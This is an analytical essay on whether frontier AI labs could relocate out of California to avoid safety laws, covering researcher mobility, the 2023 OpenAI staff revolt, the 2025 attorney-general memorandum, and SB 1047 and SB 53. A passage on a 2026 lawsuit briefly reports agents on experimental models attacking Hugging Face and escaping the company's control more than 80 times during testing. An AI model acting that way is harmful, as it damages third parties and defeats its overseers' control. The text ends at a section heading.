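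AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the top tenth of companies increased their share of AI hires from 55.8% to 73.0%. It was still more widely spread than hiring of other workers, for whom the share stayed near 83%. In the United States, Li and colleagues estimate that a company's new AI hires rise with its past AI hires to the power of 1.046, so a company with ten times as many past hires would attract about 11 times as many new ones. For other workers the power is 0.965, which gives about nine times as many.

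Yet the leading companies in AI hiring changed more often than those in other kinds of work. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from others with high scores. In the United States, 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for non-AI work. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. Some of this turnover could be noise, because there are fewer AI moves and a handful of hires can change a company's rank. But a gap this wide suggests that a lead in AI hiring was hard to keep, and DeepMind's falling share of hires since then is consistent with that.

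The study can't show whether the people who moved stayed in the same city, because it assigns each company to a region by its parent's headquarters. A researcher's move from DeepMind in London to Meta in London would count as one within the United States. A move from DeepMind to a British company would not count at all, because it would cross regions. The data include only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and they end in 2022, before most of the current boom.

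### Tied to a place, or willing to go anywhere?

Frequent moves between labs may tie researchers to a place. They can change jobs without moving house because other labs are nearby, and they would lose that if they moved away with their own lab. Silver's decision to stay in London supports this reading, as do the large London offices that OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for. The labs would have less reason to spend that money if most London researchers would happily move to San Francisco, although the offices also house sales staff and some British researchers may struggle to get American visas.

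These moves could also mean that people who change employers so readily will follow a good offer anywhere. Many researchers in the Bay Area have already moved from another country for work. The retention and hiring data don't rule this out. If Jumper, Adler and Pritzel turn out to have gone to San Francisco, they will be three more examples of researchers moving a long way for a job.

The evidence that researchers stay put is somewhat better, but it comes from one founder and from what labs spend on offices, not from a count of researchers' addresses. Even three moves from London to San Francisco would be weak evidence of whether a lab could relocate, because these researchers would have moved to a city with more employers. A lab that left the Bay Area to avoid safety rules would be asking its staff to move somewhere with fewer employers.

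## OpenAI in 2023 and 2025: two threats to leave

In November 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to quit and join Microsoft. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving the company out of California. Neither departure happened, but the staff got what they wanted within two days of their threat. People still disagree about what the talk of leaving California achieved and whether it was a threat.

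### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled it. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him, The Information reported.

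Staff and investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, but on Sunday night the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. By early Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had hired both Altman and Brockman, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Robison, 2023). Altman was to run a new AI research team there.

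That Monday the staff sent the board an open letter. About 650 people had signed when The Decoder (2023) first reported on it. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it. The signatories demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. They warned that they might otherwise go to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for all of them (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*).

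Talks continued through Tuesday while Microsoft prepared for OpenAI staff to arrive. Late that night OpenAI reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

### Why the threat was credible

The directors had to judge whether hundreds of people would really resign, and Microsoft's offer made that much easier to believe. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats to leave together, according to California Insider.

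Microsoft had good reasons to follow through on its job offer. Nadella testified that he worried about OpenAI's staff leaving en masse and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ the two men and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. It also prepared laptops and put human resources and legal staff on standby, NBC Bay Area reported.

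Nadella also acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). Split evenly among 770 people, that would be about $38 million each, though Microsoft would surely have paid some far more than others.

The new jobs were also close by. Microsoft is based near Seattle, but it set up space in the San Francisco offices of LinkedIn, which it owns. The offices were ten minutes' drive from OpenAI's main building, according to Axios' *Microsoft prepares for influx of OpenAI employees* (2023). Employees could have carried out the threat without moving house.

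OpenAI researchers had another option besides Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, another San Francisco company, offered to match the cash and shares of any who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported. The offer included staff on US visas, who can lose their right to stay in the country if they go too long without a job.

California's refusal to enforce non-competes removed another obstacle to leaving. *The OpenAI drama could only have happened in California* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) argues that a similar revolt at a French or Chinese AI company would have failed because employers there can enforce non-competes, which in China can last up to two years.

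They probably overstate this. Even with non-competes, the staff could have resigned, and losing 747 people would have put OpenAI in serious trouble. To enforce the non-competes, it would have had to sue hundreds of people it hoped to keep and fight Microsoft, which supplied much of its money and computing. But the law did matter to each person deciding whether to sign, because someone who expected to spend a year away from AI research might have hesitated. In London, garden leave could also have kept staff from starting at Microsoft the following week.

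### The part their shares played

OpenAI's staff also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase of shares from employees and other holders at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Thrive planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, according to The Information.

The sale had not closed when the board dismissed Altman. By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected it to go ahead, or at least not at that price. On Monday Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" without Altman. It was going ahead again once he returned.

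The shares therefore gave people a strong reason to want Altman back, and a reason to avoid Microsoft if they could. They gave much less reason to stay at OpenAI without him, because the shares would lose value if everyone else left. Suppose that leaving means giving up shares that would be worth S if the company stayed whole, and that the shares lose value in proportion to f, the fraction of colleagues who leave. Someone who stays then keeps shares worth (1 − f)S. If Microsoft's offer is better by M in other ways, leaving pays when

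M > (1 − f)S

M has to exceed the full value of the shares if nobody else goes, but only 3% of that value if 97% go. Each new signature therefore made the threat more believable, at least to anyone who thought the signatories meant it.

In December 2023 Business Insider reported that current and former employees had called the threat to move to Microsoft a bluff, and that some had felt pressure to sign the letter, according to Wccftech. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) recounts that staff thought of Microsoft as bureaucratic and expected to lose money by going there. These accounts come from an unknown number of people, speaking after the danger had passed. They are plausible, though, since signing was probably the best way to rescue the share sale, even for employees who didn't want to work at Microsoft. The 97% figure probably overstates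 how many people would have gone.

It shows even less about how many would have moved to another city. If Microsoft had wanted everyone in Seattle, some signatories might have preferred to work for Salesforce or Google in the Bay Area, and nobody had any reason to ask them whether they would move.

### The 2025 reports of a Californian exit

The dispute in 2025 was about charity law. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business so that investors could hold ordinary shares in it, and about $19 billion of funding depended on the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, so he could go to court to block the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could do the same because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation.

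The Markup (2025) reported that a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and unions opposed the plan, and that Meta had urged Bonta to stop it in December 2024. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but in May 2025, after prompting from Jennings and Bonta, it agreed to keep the business under the nonprofit, according to Delaware News (2025).

On 8 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives feared further trouble and had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option. SFist (2025) pointed out that a departure would have embarrassed Governor Gavin Newsom, who was preparing to run for president and didn't want California to look hostile to business.

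OpenAI told the Journal it had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. It told the San Francisco Chronicle it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). These denials and the Journal's report that executives discussed leaving may both be accurate, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

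The concentration of OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco would have made a move hard. Its offices were a smaller obstacle. The company had about 800,000 square feet in Mission Bay, according to Hoodline, but more than half of that was subleased from Uber, and OpenAI could have sublet its offices in the same way. Its researchers, however, would have had to agree to go, and many had other options in the Bay Area. Meta was making some of them enormous offers that summer, and Thinking Machines, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was in the same city. Both would have found recruiting much easier if OpenAI had announced a move to Texas.

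It is also unclear what OpenAI would have gained by leaving. Bonta's authority extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, so moving the headquarters would probably not have ended it. To escape it, OpenAI might also have had to move its staff and assets out of the state, and he could have sued long before it finished. Jennings would have kept her authority wherever the staff worked.

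In mid-October Altman told Bonta that he wanted OpenAI to stay in California, and that he would neither leave the state nor sue it if Bonta blocked the restructuring, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Journal report. Altman has since said that the company did not threaten to leave.

### The memorandum of October 2025

The California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI settled the matter in a *Memorandum of Understanding* dated 27 October 2025. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions on safety, the nonprofit's control of the business and the location of the company's headquarters.

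The agreement opens with recitals, or statements of background, some of which praise California. According to one, OpenAI has been able to grow "in large part because California is its home", including through its access to talent and ideas there. This is weak evidence about agglomeration, because both sides had reasons to like the sentence. Still, it would be odd for OpenAI to sign it if the company believed it could do the same work just as well elsewhere.

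OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California. But the promise is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission, and to both boards' fiduciary duties (the directors' legal duties of loyalty and care) under Delaware law. If the directors decided that these duties required a move, OpenAI could argue that the agreement allowed it.

The nonprofit must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the required information, and he can hire experts to review the move at the nonprofit's expense. He gets no veto, but three weeks is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. A move also wouldn't release OpenAI from the agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

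None of these terms covers where researchers work. The memorandum doesn't define "headquarters", and Anthropic's mailbox on Market Street shows that a headquarters address need not be where staff work. The closest thing to a promise about staff is a recital that the new company will continue to increase its hiring and expand its offices in the state. The recital contains no number or deadline, and OpenAI could satisfy it by hiring salespeople. Recitals don't usually create duties by themselves.

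| What OpenAI might do | Its duty under the memorandum |
| --- | --- |
| Move either headquarters out of California | Give 21 days' notice, and justify the move by the boards' duties |
| Move its researchers but keep both headquarters | None specified |
| Put all new research teams in another state | None specified |
| Stop adding staff in California | None specified, though this would contradict a recital |

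Bonta described the outcome in stronger terms. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he listed "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" among the concessions his office had secured. The firm part of the commitment concerned only headquarters and had an exception, which few readers would guess from his wording.

### Staff who could leave and a company that couldn't take them

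The staff in 2023 could have carried out their threat within days, without anyone's permission. Their threat was credible because changing jobs in San Francisco was easy. For the same reason, a threat by OpenAI to move its research in 2025 would have been much less credible. The company would have needed hundreds of researchers to agree, and anyone who didn't want to go could have taken another job in San Francisco, as the signatories had threatened to do two years earlier.

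The revolt could also support the opposite conclusion. Nearly all the staff signed a letter saying they might follow Altman out of the company, so perhaps they would have followed him to Texas. They had also shown that they could act together, which would make relocation easier because a researcher loses less by moving if most colleagues move too.

But the signatories were trying to get back a chief executive and a share sale. A move to Texas would have brought them neither, and they would have had to relocate. Most of OpenAI's staff had also joined since the revolt. Even if none of its 770 employees from 2023 had left, they would make up about 17% of the roughly 4,500 it had by March 2026.

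### Did the hint of departure win anything?

A threat to leave can work even if the company wouldn't carry it out or never makes it explicitly. OpenAI had warned in a 2024 letter that the safety bill SB 1047 could drive engineers out of California. In 2025 it spent months arguing that it was central to the state's economy. Asianet Newsable calls this a "subtle hint" that losing the company would cost California jobs and capital. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Bonta to emphasise the company's place in the city. Bonta had been ready to sue but made a deal instead, after what Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) describes as a heavy lobbying campaign.

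Some of the deal's critics think OpenAI's size got it better terms. Orson Aguilar, whose group, LatinoProsperity, belonged to the coalition against the plan, said the outcome reflected the company's tremendous influence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The coalition had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. Its model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after a similar conversion in the 1990s. OpenAI's nonprofit instead received a $130 billion stake, about 26% of the new company, and the nonprofit and the company kept largely the same directors. A year later *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board.

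The memorandum's wording gives this view some support. Under one clause, OpenAI is "now able to expand its footprint in California" as a result of the agreement, which implies it might not have expanded there without it. Bonta also treated the promise to stay as something the state had won. If OpenAI was never going to leave, it gave up very little by promising to stay, and it may have got something in return.

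The timing makes it less likely that the hint was decisive. OpenAI made its biggest concession, keeping the nonprofit in control, four months before anyone reported that it might leave. The memorandum also confirms that a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release on safety grounds, which is a lot for a company to accept if it has a strong bargaining position.

Jennings accepted the restructuring the day after the memorandum, although Delaware had few OpenAI jobs to lose. Her decision suggests that Bonta might have accepted similar terms without any talk of jobs. The comparison is rough, because the two had worked together and their decisions weren't independent. Delaware also has a different reason to worry about departures, since it earns fees from the companies registered there. The hint probably helped OpenAI somewhat, mainly by making a lawsuit politically riskier.

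The agreement prevented a lawsuit only until November 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI for developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). That July, agents running on the company's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

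This case is about how OpenAI does its research, so it is closer to a dispute over safety rules than the 2025 one was. OpenAI doesn't appear to have threatened to leave in response. Moving would not protect the company from penalties for what it has already done. But Bonta is also asking for an injunction, and if a court restricted how OpenAI may test models in California, the company would have a reason to do some testing elsewhere.

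## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: the predicted departure and what followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks. Opponents predicted that it would drive AI companies and engineers out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so the prediction was never tested. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, and the labs stayed. That is weaker evidence against the predictions than it looks, because SB 53 requires much less of the labs and most of its rules would still apply to them if they moved to another state.

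### What opponents predicted

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, assess its risks before release, and undergo outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

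In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". The letter gave no numbers and didn't say that OpenAI itself would leave. It mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead.

OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California, citing Meta's decision to withhold some advanced systems from Europe. Neither response would require researchers to move.

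Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation in the state, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. But Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener amended it.

Start-up investors were blunter. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, organised a letter from more than 130 founders warning that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (Geek News Central, *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an interview predicting that most start-ups would "simply have to relocate". The Texas Public Policy Foundation promised that states like Texas would welcome these companies.

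The founders at least gave a reason for every company to leave California. They believed that companies outside the state would not have to meet the bill's requirements.

### Encina's analysis

The forecast that looked most like research was *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), by the consultancy Encina Advisors. It concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or leave. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill, publicised the study in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

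Encina described the size of California's AI industry, argued that the bill would create legal uncertainty, and listed tax revenue that the state could lose. It didn't estimate how many companies would leave or what the bill would cost them, and it called the potential loss difficult to quantify because the industry was so young. Its evidence about start-ups came from the a16z interview, so on this point the analysis mostly repeats the view of a firm that was campaigning against the bill.

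Encina measured AI jobs using a federal category that covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. In 2023 this category had 111,259 jobs in California, and the people in them paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. OpenAI, which Encina places in the category, had 770 employees that November. Even if they had all worked in California, they would have made up 0.7% of the total. Few of the other people in the category can have worked on models that cost $100 million to train.

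The analysis also contains mistakes. It describes a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%, and CalChamber repeated the error. On one page, Encina attributes 59% of US AI job postings to Bay Area companies and 15% to all of California. The figures come from two sources that evidently count different things.

A more basic problem is that Encina's best figures could support the opposite conclusion. It says California had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies and the Bay Area received 52.6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. Encina treats these as things California could lose, but they are also advantages a company would give up by leaving. It mentions agglomeration only as a reason other American cities might attract Californian companies.

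### Wiener's reply

Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as the state's data privacy law does. A lab could avoid the bill only by giving up its business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. He added that, at the forefront of technology, "Miami and Austin are not a thing."

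He made the same point to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Ten days later OpenAI quoted her warning with approval and didn't address his reply.

If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, the founders' argument fails, because a company in Texas would have had the same duties as one in San Francisco. His reply is less effective against Lofgren's other concern, because a company could have stopped offering its largest models to Californians. But it would have lost customers and still had no reason to move its researchers.

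Wiener also pointed out that people had predicted an exodus before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that it never came. But he went too far in claiming that such predictions never come true. About two weeks after Wiener's letter to the investors, Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a new California law about transgender pupils. Even so, X kept its San Francisco staff in the Bay Area, moving them to offices in Palo Alto and San Jose.

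The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He also mentioned in his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fear of losing them may have influenced him, but he didn't give it as a reason.

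### Researchers who wanted the rules

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. At least 37 signatories were working for companies that opposed the bill.

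That is a small share of the labs' staff, and people with strong views are the most likely to sign. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side of the story, reported that a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%, with strong support among tech workers. But tech workers are a much larger group than AI researchers.

By 2026 researchers were pressuring their employers more openly. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An investor in OpenAI said AI companies' chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

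OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in September 2026 it supported two Californian laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Researchers probably weren't the only cause. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to how quickly its technology is advancing, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents. Researchers' influence also has limits. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which she took as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate.

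A lab that left California to avoid a safety rule would be asking some of its staff to relocate to escape a rule they had campaigned for. Many might still go if they cared more about their colleagues or pay than about the rule. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". If they all worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, they would be about 6% of those labs' combined staff. Even 6% could matter if it included people whose teams would stay in California with them.

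The lab would also find it hard to hide its reason for moving. A company that moves for cheaper housing can expect its staff to judge the move by how it affects them. If a lab moves to avoid a safety rule, its staff will also judge the move by their opinion of the rule, and some of those with the strongest opinions are also the hardest to replace.

### What SB 53 attaches to

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, publish much of what they write, follow their own rules and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to get permission for anything, and it sets no standard that a model must meet.

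The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The last column of the table assumes the lab continues to do business in California.

| Duty | Who has it | Would moving research staff out of California end it? |
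| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model released | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Probably not |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | No |
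| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers, as employers | Probably, for the staff who leave |

Most of these duties begin when a company trains or releases a model. The definitions don't mention where the company, its computers or its researchers are. They also don't mention doing business in California, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) addresses its SB 53 advice to companies that do.

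A state can penalise a company only if the two have some connection, and selling to Californians would normally provide one. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A lab in Texas might still argue that California has no authority over a model that it trains and uses only in Texas. This argument would be strongest against the duty to report on internal use, which is why the entry in the table is "probably not".

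The employment duties, by contrast, protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must tell these employees about their rights, for example by posting a notice in every workplace, and large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. The text doesn't limit these protections to people in California, but courts usually presume that a state's employment laws protect only people who work in that state.

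So the duties a lab could most plausibly escape by moving are those it owes its own safety staff. It would be asking them to give up a legal protection as well as their homes, and they are probably the employees most likely to object.

A lab would gain very little by leaving California. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every half hour in the first half of 2026. Compliance also takes staff time and can lead to embarrassing disclosures, but Anthropic supported the bill on the grounds that it would formalise what the labs already did (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*).

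### New York, Illinois and the European Union

A lab would find it no easier to escape comparable laws elsewhere by moving its researchers. New York's RAISE Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* identified in 2025 as a possible second major state law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so it could cover a lab that had no employees in New York but offered its model to New Yorkers.

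Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. No frontier lab has its main research site in Illinois, so the law would have very little effect if it covered only developers based there.

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit about covering companies based elsewhere. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there. It largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A lab that moved from San Francisco to Austin or Paris would have the same duties in Europe as before.

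### Offices and hiring since 2025

The prediction that AI companies would leave California returned when SB 53 was before the legislature. Albergotti asked how far lawmakers could go before the state's biggest source of tax revenue began to flee. OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", after the 1970 environmental law that opponents of new building have used to delay projects for years. OpenAI's argument is better than the forecast of an immediate exodus because it is about how a modest law might grow, but it is also much harder to test after one year.

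OpenAI was more flattering in its August 2025 public letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. It told him that California was "incredibly well positioned" because AI researchers and entrepreneurs lived there, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal and international rules in place of its own. The final law allows this only for incident reports, and only where the state designates an equivalent federal rule.

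No lab has announced that it is moving its researchers out of California because of SB 53. OpenAI has leased more offices in San Francisco since Newsom signed the law, and most of the jobs it advertised in July 2026 were in the Bay Area. Anthropic was still advertising some research jobs only in San Francisco in spring 2026. Both companies were also expanding in New York and London, but they were growing fast enough to do that without shrinking in California.

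Fan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*, counts 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in California, one more than Encina found in 2024. The brief comes from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that had opposed SB 53 and so had no obvious reason to favor the law's supporters. However, the brief appeared in the month the law took effect, so it can't show what happened afterwards.

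These figures rule out the sudden exodus that some opponents had predicted for a stricter bill, but not a small effect. Companies choose large offices months or years in advance, and nobody publishes a count of researchers by state, so a lab could have started placing a few more new teams in Seattle or New York without anyone outside noticing. The AI industry was also growing very quickly, so California might have gained even more jobs without SB 53, although it is hard to see why such a light law would have reduced hiring much.

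### What a prior-approval rule would change

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill that prompted the forecasts. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable precautions and submit to audits, and would have forbidden some releases. SB 53 requires them to explain what precautions they take. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 included annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill.

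Even SB 1047 wasn't a prior-approval rule, which would require a developer to show that a model is safe before training, using or releasing it. Wiener stressed in both letters that the bill required no licence, and noted that Sam Altman had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023. So if Newsom had signed it and every lab had stayed, that still wouldn't have shown how labs would respond to a rule that made them wait for permission.

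A little algebra helps to show what would matter. Suppose a rule costs a lab B, moving its researchers costs M, and moving would let it escape a fraction e of the rule's cost. Moving pays when

eB > M

If the rule costs the lab $4 billion and moving costs $1 billion, for example, moving saves money only if it lets the lab avoid more than a quarter of the rule's cost.

| Rule | Cost of the rule (B) | Share escaped by moving (e) |
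| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Small | Close to zero |
| SB 1047, if Wiener was right about its reach | Larger | Close to zero |
| Approval before offering a model to Californians | Possibly very large | Close to zero |
| Approval before training or testing a model in California | Possibly very large | Close to one |

Labs have stayed in California under SB 53, but both B and e are small there, so we can infer almost nothing about the last row and not much about the third. In the third row, though, a lab would have little reason to move its researchers, however much it disliked the rule. It might instead stop selling to Californians, as Lofgren feared, which wouldn't require moving anyone.

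The last row is the dangerous one for California, partly because such a rule would give researchers less reason to stay. Staff who refuse to follow a lab out of the Bay Area can normally join another one nearby. If no lab could train or test frontier models there without approval, those jobs would be less attractive, and the researchers who cared most about frontier work might be willing to leave. A lab that left early could also get ahead of rivals still waiting for permission. Moving would bring no such advantage under a rule that covered everyone who sold in California.

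What a rule covers may therefore affect labs' decisions to move more than how strict it is. A strict rule that covers every developer doing business in the state gives labs less reason to move than a moderate one that covers only work done there. However, a state may want to control training and testing because they can be dangerous before a model has any customers, and its authority is clearest over work done inside its borders.

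California may soon provide better evidence. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide how strict the standards become and whether they apply to every lab that sells in California or only to work done there.

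## Two government research bodies ordered to move: how many experts went

No frontier lab has moved its main research staff to another region, so the best-documented cases come from governments. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered most of the staff of two research agencies to move from Washington to Kansas City, and about a quarter of them went. In the 2000s Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved most of its London work to Newport, in south Wales, and about a tenth of the affected staff went.

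Economists have also studied scientists and inventors who moved by choice, partly to pay less tax. Those studies are the strongest evidence that top researchers respond to policy, but they measure how many people choose to move each year rather than how many would follow an employer that relocated.

### Washington to Kansas City

The Economic Research Service (ERS) is the closer comparison with a lab, because it employs mostly economists, who study farming, food and the rural economy. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards research grants, so its scientists mostly manage other people's research.

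The agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, announced in August 2018 that both agencies would leave Washington and chose Kansas City in June 2019. He wanted to cut costs, recruit more easily and bring the agencies closer to farmers. Staff had about a month to decide whether to move and until 30 September to start work there. Perdue (2019) told a senator that the July deadline had not changed and that USDA would consider hardship cases individually. Staff had to decide before they knew where their office would be, because USDA didn't sign a permanent lease until October.

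USDA agreed to pay for house-hunting, travel, moving, and selling a home or ending a lease, according to Federal News Network's *USDA relocation could cut existing ERS, NIFA workforces in half*. USDA refused the union's request for a relocation bonus. Yet some employees who had declined to move accepted $10,000 from USDA to leave, Federal News Network reported.

The table combines USDA's figures from the two reports.

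| | ERS | NIFA | Both | Share of those asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received a relocation letter | 171 | 224 | 395 | 100% |
| Had agreed to move by July 2019 | 72 | 73 | 145 | 37% |
| Had moved by 30 September | 16 | 45 | 61 | 15% |
| Had a later moving date | 38 | 22 | 60 | 15% |

Even if everyone with a later date went, the total would be 121, or 31%. The Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020) says about 75% of affected employees declined and left, which would mean about 100 went.

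These percentages probably overstate how many of the original staff were willing to move. USDA planned to relocate 547 posts but sent only 395 letters. Many of the other posts were already vacant. But staff who wanted to stay in Washington had ten months' warning before the letters went out, and the union said a few dozen people had left by then.

USDA's internal briefings had predicted that 65% to 75% of ERS staff would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. USDA publicly estimated that the move would save taxpayers $300 million over 15 years, but GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) points out that this estimate left out the cost of losing staff. The Agricultural and Applied Economics Association included the value of lost research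 and estimated that the move would cost between $83 million and $182 million.

### Vacancies, output and recovery

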